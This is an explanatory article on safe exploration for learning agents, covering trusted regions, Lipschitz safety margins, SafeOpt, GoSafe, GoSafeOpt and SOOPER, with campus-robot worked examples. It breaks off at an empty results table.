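# Expanding a trusted region of behavior step by step through human review and safe exploration

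## What a trusted region is and why it has to grow

A trusted region is the set of behaviors that an agent may use without asking anyone first. The agent can be a robot, a program that writes and runs code, or a procedure for choosing medical treatments, as long as it acts repeatedly and some of the actions open to it would do harm. Its operators start with a small set of behaviors that they have reason to think are safe, then expand it as they collect measurements or as people approve additions. Aircraft engineers have long tested new designs this way, and since the 2010s machine learning researchers have turned the practice into algorithms with accompanying proofs. Every such proof rests on assumptions, so how fast the region can grow depends on what one is prepared to assume.

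### The basic loop

The *state* of a delivery robot on a university campus is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, its speed and whether the ground is wet. An *action* is a single choice available to it in that state, such as turning left or braking. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Keep to the paved paths and stop for pedestrians" would be a policy if somebody wrote it out in enough detail.

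Suppose that each patch of ground has a stability score, high on flat pavement and low on a steep wet bank, and that the robot may tip over wherever the score is below 10. The score is the *safety function*, f, and 10 is the *threshold*, h. The robot does not know f in advance and can measure it only roughly, and only where it drives. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) states the usual requirement that every input x the agent tries, from the first step of learning onward, must satisfy f(x) ≥ h.

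On its first day the robot may use one paved circuit around the library, which its operators have inspected. Suppose it measures a score of 16 at the edge of the pavement, and the operators know the score cannot fall by more than 2 per metre. Ground up to 3 metres from that edge then scores at least 10, so the robot may drive there too, although it never has. The new readings it takes there may be enough to certify a further strip. The general method is to act inside the region, gather evidence, certify neighboring behavior, widen the region, and repeat. Human review can replace the measurement, as when an operator checks a proposed shortcut and approves it.

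The loop may not continue. If the robot measures only 10.5 at its new edge, the next strip is 25 centimetres wide, and the region stops growing where the true score falls toward 10.

### Truly safe, certified safe and done before

The truly safe set, the certified set and the agent's record are easy to confuse. The truly safe set contains every behavior whose score is at or above the threshold, whether or not anyone knows it. The certified set is the trusted region, the behavior that the evidence so far, combined with the operators' assumptions, shows to be safe. The agent's record is the list of things it has done. On the campus, the three differ in several ways.

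| Behavior | Truly safe | Certified safe | Done before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daily circuit around the library | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The strip of lawn beside it, not yet driven | Yes | Yes | No |
| A flat courtyard beyond a steep bank | Yes | No | No |
| A road crossing at a blind bend, used ten times without an accident | No | No | Yes |
| A lawn with a hidden drop, certified from readings nearby | No | Yes | No |

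Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) point out in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that an agent restricted to safe trials can certify only the options that a chain of safe steps connects to its starting point, so it may never learn of a better option beyond an unsafe gap.

The blind bend shows why a clean record is weak evidence. If each crossing carries a one in a hundred chance of a collision, ten crossings will pass without incident about 90 percent of the time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a model in which the agent never observes how likely a disaster was, since in the real world one sees only whether it happened.

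A safety guarantee is meant to rule out the hidden drop. The drop was possible here because the guarantee assumed that the score falls by no more than 2 per metre, and that assumption was false. Any proof that the trusted region lies inside the truly safe set depends on assumptions like this one, and it usually also allows a small probability of failure.

### Why trial and error fails

An agent could find out which actions are safe by trying them. Most learning algorithms do roughly that, and it works very well where mistakes do little harm. *Trial without Error* (2017) notes that researchers who train agents on Atari games do not mind if the agents die millions of times while mastering a game. The game restarts after each death, whereas a *catastrophe*, as this literature uses the word, is an error that cannot be repaired afterwards. Even a small accident can qualify, such as losing a robot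 in the campus lake.

Learning theory measures success by *regret*, which is the total reward of some reference, such as an experienced operator or the best possible policy, minus the agent's total reward. The usual aim is for regret per time step to shrink toward zero as the number of steps, T, grows. A robot that wastes its first month on slow routes can still meet this aim, because the loss is small when averaged over ten years. The robot in the lake loses a full day's deliveries every day, so its regret per step does not shrink toward zero.

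In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to what they call the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell beforehand which is which.

Suppose the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and that two possible worlds differ only in which action leads to each. The agent starts with no evidence about which world it is in, so it picks the first action with the same probability p in both. It therefore lands in Hell with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. In that world, its expected regret relative to an agent that knows the way to Heaven is at least (T − 1)/2. This regret grows in proportion to T, so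 the average loss per step does not shrink to zero. Learning doesn't help, because the agent has no decisions left to make by the time it learns anything. Avoiding the choice doesn't help either, since an agent that always takes a harmless option worth 0.5 per step still loses about 0.5 per step compared with one that went to Heaven.

A weaker standard would ask only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell meets this standard easily, since every action there is as good as any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that must meet even this standard in every environment a computer could simulate will end up either destroyed or incapacitated. However many times the agent has tried a course of action, there is a computable world that has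 looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which the next attempt brings maximal reward forever. To guarantee that it would do well in that world, the agent has to try again, so it tries everything over and over. If one of the things it tries has at least a probability ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. The only alternative is that the agent becomes unable to bring about its own destruction. The paper calls such an agent incapacitated, because anything able to act freely in the real world is also able to destroy itself.

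The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world yields near-maximal reward forever, which seems mild. The bigger limitation is that it concerns an extreme kind of agent, one that rules nothing out in advance. An agent with firmer prior beliefs may decide that further experiments are not worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. But the agent then relies on those beliefs for its safety, so it needs a source for them.

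### What the agent has to know from outside

Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, avoids the problem by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before they had explored very much. Training in a simulator or a laboratory makes errors recoverable, but Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not contain. The remaining option is to give the agent knowledge that it did not get by trying things, either in advance or through someone it can ask.

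Knowledge given in advance usually has two parts, a safe start and a smoothness assumption, and neither is much use without the other. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, whose test case is a rover on unmapped terrain, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent begins somewhere safe. But a robot that knows only that the library circuit is safe knows nothing about the ground a metre to the left. To judge that ground, it must also assume that similar states have similar safety scores, as the limit of 2 per metre allowed it to do. If the score can jump, a reading of 16 here is compatible with a pit right next to it. Sui and colleagues describe a medical example, in which physicians with many untried therapies start with those that resemble known safe ones and work outward.

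This premise is a stronger assumption when "similar" is hard to define. Distance in metres works fairly well for a robot on a lawn, but the right measure for a coding agent is much less clear. Two commands to delete a folder may differ by a single letter, yet one clears temporary files and the other removes the only copy of a year's data.

A robot can ask a person for information it can't get by measurement. For example, an operator who knows the building can tell it which of two identical doors opens onto a stairwell, so it doesn't have to risk a fall to find out. But the robot still has to decide when to ask. Unless it asks at every step, it has to judge whether its current situation is close enough to one it has already asked about, so it again relies on an assumption about similarity.

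### Why a fixed region will not do

A trusted region that never grows beyond the exact cases it started with would leave the agent nothing to do. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice, so even slightly different light or a bicycle by the door would put a familiar scene outside the region. Taylor et al. (2016) describe the same problem in manufacturing, where a system that has studied 10,000 screwdrivers and counts only those as screwdrivers may report that it cannot make a new one.

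A fixed region with some tolerance built in avoids that absurdity, but it still limits the agent to the best policy inside the region. If the fastest route to the clinic crosses the main square and the square is outside the region, the robot will keep taking a slower route no matter how many safe deliveries it makes. When the university opens a new building, every delivery there will need a person.

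### Conservative concepts and conservative planning

There is a middle ground between accepting only exact copies of the examples and accepting anything that fits them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early account of it in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital. He calls a concept conservative if it is simple but includes as few things as possible.

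In the first illustration, someone has a category of numbers in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. "Odd numbers" is simple and fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are otherwise not much like the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" adds only five numbers that nobody has asked about, and "primes from 3 to 19" adds three. A list of the four yes answers adds none, but it is no longer simple. The list represents what has been done before, the primes are a cautious guess at what may come next, and the true category is still unknown.

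A less abstract case is the problem of getting an AI system to make a burrito that is safe to eat, known as the burrito problem. The designers might show the system five safe burritos and five other objects. If it learns the simplest rule that separates them, the rule need not exclude poison unless one of the other objects contained some. Even if those objects include a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, the system may still accept one laced with ricin. A narrow concept is meant to spare the designers from listing every poison, because the five safe burritos all happened to be free of them. The concept has to apply to the burritos themselves and not to images of them, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

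Conservative planning extends the idea from goals to the plans for reaching them. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients at a shop and cook them rather than build nanomachinery to assemble one, because the first plan resembles how people usually make burritos. If an unusual step still looks better on other grounds, the system can refer it to the user before acting. If the user's approval also counts for later plans, the trusted region has grown by one step.

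Yudkowsky does not claim that any of this is sufficient. A powerful optimizer that searches everything a concept admits may find the one dangerous instance, so a concept that safety depends on can have no loopholes. The proposal also has nothing like a measured score or threshold, so there is no way yet to prove that a given extension is safe. Taylor et al. were unsure what should count as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether such concepts form a natural kind.

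### From flight tests to mentors

The use of scores and thresholds came from engineering. Test pilots expand an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and maneuvers cleared for use, from the slow end upward. Tech Briefs describes a NASA method for flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart. Pilots begin at low speed with a cautious estimate of where flutter sets in, then fly faster as the data improve the estimate. Hicks, Cooper and Sefic, in *Flight Test Techniques for the X-29A Aircraft*, report that this procedure required particular precision for an unstable airframe with forward-swept wings, of a kind nobody had flown. In machine learning, Moldovan and Abbeel restricted exploration in 2012 to policies that leave the agent able to return, and in 2015 Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, which widens a certified set by statistical inference from noisy measurements. In control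 engineering, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let any learning algorithm steer a robot and override it only when the safety guarantee requires it or when new observations undermine confidence in that guarantee. Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound for environments with traps by letting the agent hand some decisions to an advisor, a result announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2019). Plaut and colleagues later proved such a bound for infinitely many states, using a *mentor* who shows what they would do when the agent asks. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the work on measured thresholds to environments where the same action can have different outcomes.

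## Choosing the starting region and what is being trusted

The campus robot's starting region, S0, was a paved circuit around the library that its operators had inspected. This description doesn't specify whether they approved the ground, driving on it at walking pace, or the program that steered the robot around it. The operators should decide this before they define S0, because it determines how much each later approval or measurement covers.

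### Units of trust

| Unit | What one approval or measurement covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter setting, such as a steering gain of 0.6 | A complete run with that setting | The same setting from a different starting point |
| A state, such as a patch of ground | Being there | What the robot does there |
| A state-action pair, such as turning left at the library steps | That move in that state | The moves that follow |
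| A whole policy | Everything the policy does, often only on average | One unlucky run |
| A category of command, such as reading files | Every command that fits the description | What a particular command does to the files it meets |

Parameter settings are the simplest unit to trust. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) treats each setting of a flying robot's controller as a single input and counts it as safe if its performance very probably exceeds a minimum. Each test gives one score for the whole run, but that score applies only to the conditions in which the run began. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) note in *GoSafeOpt* that if those conditions vary, the first trusted settings must be safe from every state in which a run might begin.

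States are a finer unit. In the rover work of Turchetta and colleagues, a state joins the usable region only if its score is high enough and the rover can both reach it and get back. State-action pairs are finer still, so an operator can permit braking at the top of a slope but forbid accelerating there. This makes the list longer, since a thousand states with ten actions each make ten thousand pairs.

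Coding agents mostly define what is trusted by category of action. According to Anthropic's documentation, its agent Claude Code can read and search files without approval. A user who approves a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) can choose not to be asked again, and that approval then holds permanently for that command in that project directory. The same choice for file edits expires when the session ends. Anthropic says a rule saved from a prompt covers only what the option named, but the same command may later run on different files. The categories also aren't based on a safety score, so approving one command gives no measured evidence about similar ones.

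### Where the first region comes from

A hand-built controller is often the easiest starting point. Sukhija and colleagues suggest that a mobile robot could start with a policy that barely moves it. Such a policy is easy to check, but running it provides little information about other behavior.

Demonstrations by a skilled person contain more useful behavior, though they are evidence only about the situations that person met. A simulator can cover far more situations, including dangerous ones, but its physics never exactly matches the real world. The usual remedy is to set a limit on the error and look for a policy that stays safe under every version of the physics within that limit, so safety then depends on the limit being correct.

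Starting with read-only and reversible actions requires no data and is sensible for software, where operators can often restore a file from a backup. But "read-only" describes only the effect on the file. If an agent reads a password and copies it into a public log, the password file is unchanged, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

### SOOPER: starting from a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a whole policy that is cautious and not especially good. This policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. SOOPER uses it as the fallback, and usually also as the initial version of the policy it improves.

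Collisions and other harms add to a running cost, with later costs discounted slightly, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost is at most a budget d. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then hands over to the cautious policy. If the sum is below d, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy acts. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, SOOPER takes the action if the estimate is 5 but not if it is 7. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty in SOOPER's learned model of the environment, so unfamiliar actions have high estimated costs at first, which fall as data come in.

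The new policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. The agent therefore does better by finding behavior that collects more reward without triggering the takeover. A bonus for visiting uncertain states drives the expansion.

Wendl and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also bound total regret over N episodes by a quantity of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes the following:

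- Random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution.
- The Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, reward and cost are known. These limit how fast each can change.
- The complexity of the dynamics has a known bound.
- The cautious policy meets the budget under every model of the world that the initial evidence allows.

The last assumption concerns the starting region and is the hardest to check. If the real world lies outside that initial set of models, the cautious policy may be unsafe, and SOOPER has no other fallback. The method also works in episodes, with a reset after each, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets as an open problem.

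In five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the cautious policy had trained in, SOOPER always kept to the budget and matched or beat every rival that also did. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of its simulator-trained starting policy and stayed within the limit across five repetitions. It also improved safely from a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, but the simulator-trained policy had produced those recordings, so this starting point still depended on the simulator.

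Another experiment compared starting points on a task where the robot had to reach a target half the usual size. A hand-built fallback that only braked kept the robot within its limits, but learning was slower than with a trained cautious policy as the fallback. The versions that had to learn their new policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. In a different task, three starting policies all led to optimal performance despite differing in caution.

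These results are encouraging for the method but less informative about the theorem. The working version estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks, which isn't guaranteed to meet the proof's conditions. The simulated costs are also averages, typically over 128 runs, so a policy can pass even if some runs exceed the budget.

### The safely reachable set

Even a perfect S0 limits what the agent can ever certify. Suppose the agent can learn each safety score to within an error ε. Sui and colleagues define one step of expansion from a set S as

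R(S) = S together with every x for which some x′ in S satisfies f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h,

where d(x′, x) is the distance between the two behaviors and L is the Lipschitz constant, 2 per metre on the campus. Applying R to S0, then to the result, and so on without end gives the *safely reachable set*. An agent that knows f only to within ε can never certify anything outside it, so the benchmark for such an agent is the best behavior inside the set. Later work keeps this benchmark: *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still guarantees only a near-best point within the reachable set.

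For example, along a straight line running east from the library, the stability score is 16 for the first 5 metres, then falls by 2 per metre into a ditch, crossing the threshold of 10 at 8 metres. The score drops to 8, then rises back to 10 at 10 metres, where a flat courtyard begins. With ε = 0.5, the robot can use a reading of 16 at 5 metres to certify ground up to (16 − 0.5 − 10)/2 = 2.75 metres further on, at 7.75 metres. The score there is 10.5, which leaves exactly 10 after subtracting the error. The next step therefore has length zero, and the robot never certifies the courtyard even though it is safe.

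One long step can't cross the ditch either. If a reading on the near side certified a point in the courtyard, it would also certify every point in between, because those are closer. Some of those points score below 10, so this can't happen if L is correct. If there were a footbridge, the region could grow across it.

*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling heat-driven sound oscillations, shows the same trap with SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues' algorithm. In the paper's test problem, inputs from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 were safe, and the best input was 14. SafeOpt started in the lower range and never reached 14.

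Methods that don't use a Lipschitz constant can also get stuck in the starting region. Many of them judge safety directly from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untried input. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, prove that with the usual choices, points far enough from the data are too uncertain to pass the safety test. In their example, which has ten readings and requires safety at two standard deviations, every point more than about 0.56 from the data fails, and the second safe region is over 0.7 away. An expert can supply safe data from each region. Li and colleagues instead add data from a related earlier task, which can make it possible to certify the far region if the two tasks are alike.

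### GoSafe: trying a policy from outside the region

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gives robots another way to reach safe regions that are disconnected from the starting one. SafeOpt runs a policy and uses only the score at the end of the trial. But a robot usually takes some time to fail, and a monitor can intervene during that time.

GoSafe marks pairs of a policy and a starting state as trusted. It first expands the set of trusted policies in small steps from the normal starting state. It then varies the starting state too, to learn which policies are safe from which states. After that, it tries a policy from outside the trusted region, starting in a state for which it already has a backup policy. If the robot reaches the border of the states that some backup covers, GoSafe switches to a backup proven safe from there. If the run finishes without a switch, GoSafe adds the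 new policy to the trusted region and resumes small steps around it. An interrupted policy may have been safe, so GoSafe can retry it once the backups cover more states.

This crosses gaps between policies, but not gaps between states. It would not get the campus robot over the ditch, because the robot may not enter a state that no backup covers. For the same reason, GoSafe is sure to find the best policy only if backups can cover every state that policy passes through. The method also doesn't help when harm is immediate, as when a single command erases a disk.

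The test used a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm, whose controller had two adjustable gains. After 20 small-step trials and 100 more to learn backups, GoSafe began trying gains outside the region. It cut most of these trials short but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped. A rival method that tolerates failures found a similar controller in far fewer trials, taking 28 in one run, with 10 failures, and 18 in another, with 7.

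Its second stage requires the most work. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scalable Safe Exploration for Global Optimization of Dynamical Systems* that the number of trials can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that someone has to reset the robot to arbitrary states. Their replacement, GoSafeOpt, collects backups without extra trials. If what happens next depends only on the current state, a policy that completed a safe run is a valid backup from every state it passed through.

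The switching rule also allows for the time between sensor readings. Let m be a backup's proven safety margin, r the distance from the current state to one where that backup has worked, and Ξ the farthest the state can move before the next reading. L is now the limit on how fast safety changes with the state. The trial continues only while some backup satisfies m ≥ L·(r + Ξ). With a margin of 6, an L of 2 and a Ξ of 1, the robot must stay within 2 units of a state where the backup has worked. The rule suits limits that apply at each moment, such as distance from a wall. It does not cover harm that adds up, because the harm before the switch and the harm after it can each be acceptable while their total exceeds a budget. SOOPER handles that case by carrying a running total of the harm.

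In 20 runs of 200 trials on a simulated seven-jointed arm, GoSafeOpt reached a region disconnected from the one it started in and came very close to the best policy that an exhaustive search could find. SafeOpt barely improved on its starting policy. On average, 99.9 percent of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, and the failures happened during small steps, not during exploration outside the trusted region. On the real arm, following a path beside a wall, GoSafeOpt had no failures in three runs of 50 trials and found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They used a simulator and controlled trials on the arm to choose the method's settings.

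### Signs of a bad start

A starting region can be too small for the agent to learn from. If no behavior in S0 scores more than ε above the threshold, the expansion rule adds nothing, however many readings the agent takes. A robot that barely moves has a similar problem under GoSafeOpt, because its runs pass through few states and so yield few backups. Operators can track how often the fallback takes over. In SOOPER's simulated race-car task, takeovers became less frequent during training. If they stay frequent, that suggests the agent is not learning to move beyond the starting policy.

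The opposite fault is a starting region that contains behavior nobody checked. If operators inspect the library circuit on a dry afternoon but record the approved region as "the circuit," their approval also covers the circuit in icy conditions. Approving the search command "find" would allow deletion too if the approval covered the option that deletes every file found. SafeOpt assumes that everything in S0 meets the threshold, and its trusted set never shrinks, so any unsafe behavior in S0 stays trusted.

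## Extending the region from measured safety margins

The campus robot certified 3 metres of new ground from one reading and a limit on how fast the score can fall. That calculation left out measurement error, which the general rule must include.

### The margin rule

Suppose the agent tries a behavior x and gets a reading y that differs from the true safety score f(x) by at most E. Suppose also that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance d. Then every behavior x′ that satisfies

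y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

is safe. The proof takes two lines:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′), because the score cannot change faster than L allows;

f(x) ≥ y − E, because the reading is at most E too high, so f(x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The reading therefore certifies every behavior within a distance of (y − E − h)/L of the tested behavior. If everything in S0 is safe, the first trial is safe, everything it certifies is safe, and so the second trial is safe. By induction, the agent never tries an unsafe behavior. This guarantee is certain, whereas most in the field allow a small probability of failure.

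*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that control engineers have long used this argument, and that it still holds under weaker conditions. The error limit E can differ between behaviors and change over time. Any known function of distance that starts at zero and rises continuously can replace L·d, which helps when a score can change sharply over short distances but not over long ones.

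### One example with three values of L

Suppose the campus robot carries parcels on a roof rack, and x is the load in kilograms. Its stability score is f(x) = 0.6 − 0.2x and the threshold is h = 0, so the robot is safe up to 3 kilograms and tips over beyond that. The operators know only that the empty rack is safe and that readings are off by at most E = 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every reading happens to equal the true score and that the robot always tries the heaviest trusted load.

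If the operators assume L = 1, a trial at load x moves the edge of the region to

x + (0.6 − 0.2x − 0.1)/1 = 0.8x + 0.5.

Starting from the empty rack, the edge moves to 0.5 kg, then 0.9, 1.22 and 1.48. Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2.5 kg, so the edge comes within 0.1 kg of that point after 15 trials but never reaches it. The rule cannot extend the edge into the last half kilogram, from 2.5 to 3 kg, because the true score there is less than 0.1 and a reading that low could be entirely error.

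With the correct value, L = 0.2, the first reading certifies loads up to (0.6 − 0.1)/0.2 = 2.5, so the robot can reach in one step the load it could only approach before.

If the operators assume L = 0.1, the first reading certifies everything up to 5 kilograms. The true score at 5 kilograms is −0.4, so the robot tips over on its second trial. The operators had no sign of this in the data, since the only reading so far was accurate and well above the threshold.

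Overestimating L only slowed the robot down here, because it could try any load. Many algorithms can try only a fixed grid of candidates, and then an overestimate can stop the region from growing further. If the parcels come in steps of 0.25 kilograms and L = 1, the region stops at 1.5 kilograms, because the margin there certifies only another 0.2 and the next candidate is 0.25 away. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) covers an extreme case where each behavior is a string of yes-or-no choices and distance is the number of choices that differ. Different behaviors are always at least 1 apart, so if the estimate of L is too large, the region may never grow beyond the behaviors already tried. When that happens, the method corrects its estimate using the recent trial with the largest margin. This lets the region grow again, but getting stuck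 is not evidence that safety changes more slowly than the original estimate implied.

Random errors also affect where growth stops. In the example, the edge would approach 2 kilograms if every reading were 0.1 too low and 3 kilograms if every reading were 0.1 too high. It could never pass 3 while E and L are valid. Near the edge, a safe trial can look like a failure. A load of 2.8 kilograms has a true score of 0.04 but could give a reading of −0.06, and an operator who sees a negative number may hit the emergency stop. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* suggests setting E to twice the real error limit where false alarms are a serious problem. The region is then smaller, but every certified behavior has a true score high enough that its reading cannot fall below the threshold.

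### How SafeOpt works

The margin rule uses one reading at a time. If the robot carries the same load 20 times, the rule doesn't use the average of the 20 readings, which would usually be more accurate than any one of them. In SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues instead combine all the readings with a Gaussian process, which gives each input x a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that is small near the data and larger further away. A function called the *kernel* sets how strongly the scores of two inputs are correlated, and so how much a reading at one affects the prediction for the other.

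Each round of SafeOpt has five steps.

1. It computes an interval for every behavior, μ(x) ± β·σ(x), where β is the *confidence factor*. It keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for that behavior, so the bounds can tighten but never loosen. Call the lower end ℓ(x) and the upper end u(x).
2. It updates the trusted region. A new behavior x′ joins if some trusted x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. This is the margin rule with ℓ(x) in place of y − E.
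3. It finds the expanders. A trusted x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the region, so that trying x could certify something new if its score turned out to be as high as the data allow.
4. It finds the possible maximizers, which are the trusted behaviors whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the region. The rest cannot be the best trusted behavior if the intervals are right.
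5. Among the expanders and possible maximizers, it tries the one with the widest interval, and then starts again with the new reading.

Suppose that L = 1 and the robot's region currently ends at 1.5 kilograms. Three of the trusted loads might look like this:

| Load | ℓ | u | ℓ certifies up to | u would certify up to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 | Possible maximizer |
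| 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.30 | 1.48 | Neither |
| 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.50 | 1.88 | Expander |

Of these three loads, SafeOpt tries 1.4 kilograms, whose interval is 0.38 wide. It skips the 1-kilogram load, even though that load's score is less certain than the empty rack's, because a better estimate of it could not enlarge the region or change which load is chosen as best.

SafeOpt uses expanders because a simpler algorithm can get stuck. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a version that always tries the trusted behavior with the highest upper bound. That version sometimes neglected low-scoring behaviors at the edge of the region, which it had to test in order to reach better behaviors beyond them.

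The original SafeOpt uses a single function for both safety and performance, so the empty rack is the best choice in the table, and a delivery robot that maximized stability would never carry anything. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) separated the two in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, because an aggressive robot controller can follow its path closely and still exceed the limits of its motors. Their version has one performance function and any number of safety functions, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a run. A new setting must pass the test for every safety function. They used this version to tune the controller of a real quadrotor.

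### What SafeOpt guarantees

The user picks a failure probability δ and an accuracy ε. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial satisfies f(x) ≥ h and, after a finite number of trials, SafeOpt recommends a behavior that scores within ε of the best one in the safely reachable set. The failure probability δ covers both guarantees for the whole run, regardless of its length.

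The theorem has several conditions:

- Everything in S0 is safe.
- L is a valid limit on how fast f changes.
- The measurement noise averages zero and has a known bound.
- A number called the *norm* of f, which measures how tall and how wiggly f is, does not exceed a known bound B.
- The algorithm computes β from B by a particular formula.

The setting also matters. There is a finite list of behaviors, and no trial changes the conditions under which the next one begins.

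The first tests used recorded data, so nobody was at risk. One test recommended films to users whose ratings were already on file, and counted a film as unsafe if the user had rated it below the overall average. SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had given top marks, and its first four suggestions were all safe. A standard algorithm with no safety rule suggested *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had disliked, on its fourth try. Another test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, where a bad electrode setting can be painful. In both tests SafeOpt covered much of the reachable set and very rarely made an unsafe choice.

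Sui and colleagues also describe a shortcut that later became popular in robotics. The algorithm can certify x′ directly whenever the lower bound ℓ(x′) is above the threshold, instead of extrapolating from a trusted neighbor. It then needs no value for L, but its safety depends entirely on the intervals, and so on β.

### The confidence factor and the function norm

SafeOpt requires confidence intervals that contain the fixed function f at every input and in every round at once. Two standard deviations either side of the prediction give a 95 percent interval only for a single input, and only if f is a random draw from the Gaussian process.

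The β that achieves this can be huge. The original paper multiplies σ by the square root of

2B + 300·γ·ln³(t/δ),

where t counts the trials and γ measures how much t readings could reveal about the function. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the interval at the tenth trial extends more than 300 standard deviations each way. An algorithm that used it would hardly ever certify anything. Later work brought the multiplier down to

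β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R reflects the size of the noise, γ now refers to the readings before the current trial, and B bounds the norm itself where the original formula bounded its square. This is small enough to use in some cases, but it can never be smaller than B.

The norm depends on the kernel as well as on the function. A useful fact, which *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* uses in place of a Lipschitz constant, is that

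|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·√(2(1 − k(x, x′)))

when the kernel k gives every input a correlation of 1 with itself. Suppose a function equals 1 at one input and −1 at another. If the kernel treats the two inputs as unrelated, so that k = 0, the norm must be at least 1.4. If it treats them as close neighbors with k = 0.9, the norm must be at least 4.5, because the function changes a lot where the kernel expects little change. A bound on the norm is therefore a smoothness assumption too, but one in units that nobody has much feeling for.

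Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that there is currently no way to derive a reliable bound on the norm from what engineers usually know about a system. The mathematical literature has many exact descriptions of the norm, but the numerical methods based on them generally give lower bounds, and safety requires an upper bound. Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because it is hard to say what "very large" means for this norm, and too large a value stops the region from growing.

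### What happens when β or the norm is wrong

Most people who implemented SafeOpt avoided the issue by setting β to a constant. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports values of 2 in the rover work by Turchetta and colleagues, 3 in GoSafe and 4 in GoSafeOpt. The theorem's safety guarantee no longer applies when β is set this way. The good safety records in those experiments are evidence that the methods worked on those robots, but the proof does not account for those records.

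To find out how much this matters, Fiedler and his co-authors generated 100 random functions with a known norm of 10. For each function, they produced 10,000 sets of noisy readings and checked whether the intervals with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the intervals missed part of the function for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, though this number varied enormously between functions.

An interval can miss the function somewhere without causing the algorithm to make an unsafe choice, so they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run and a valid L throughout. With the shortcut β = 2, the worst function had 2,862 runs that broke the safety limit. They then computed β properly, with δ = 0.01, but set the norm bound to 2.5. The worst function then had 1,338 runs that broke the limit. With the correct norm of 10, no runs broke it on any function.

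| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
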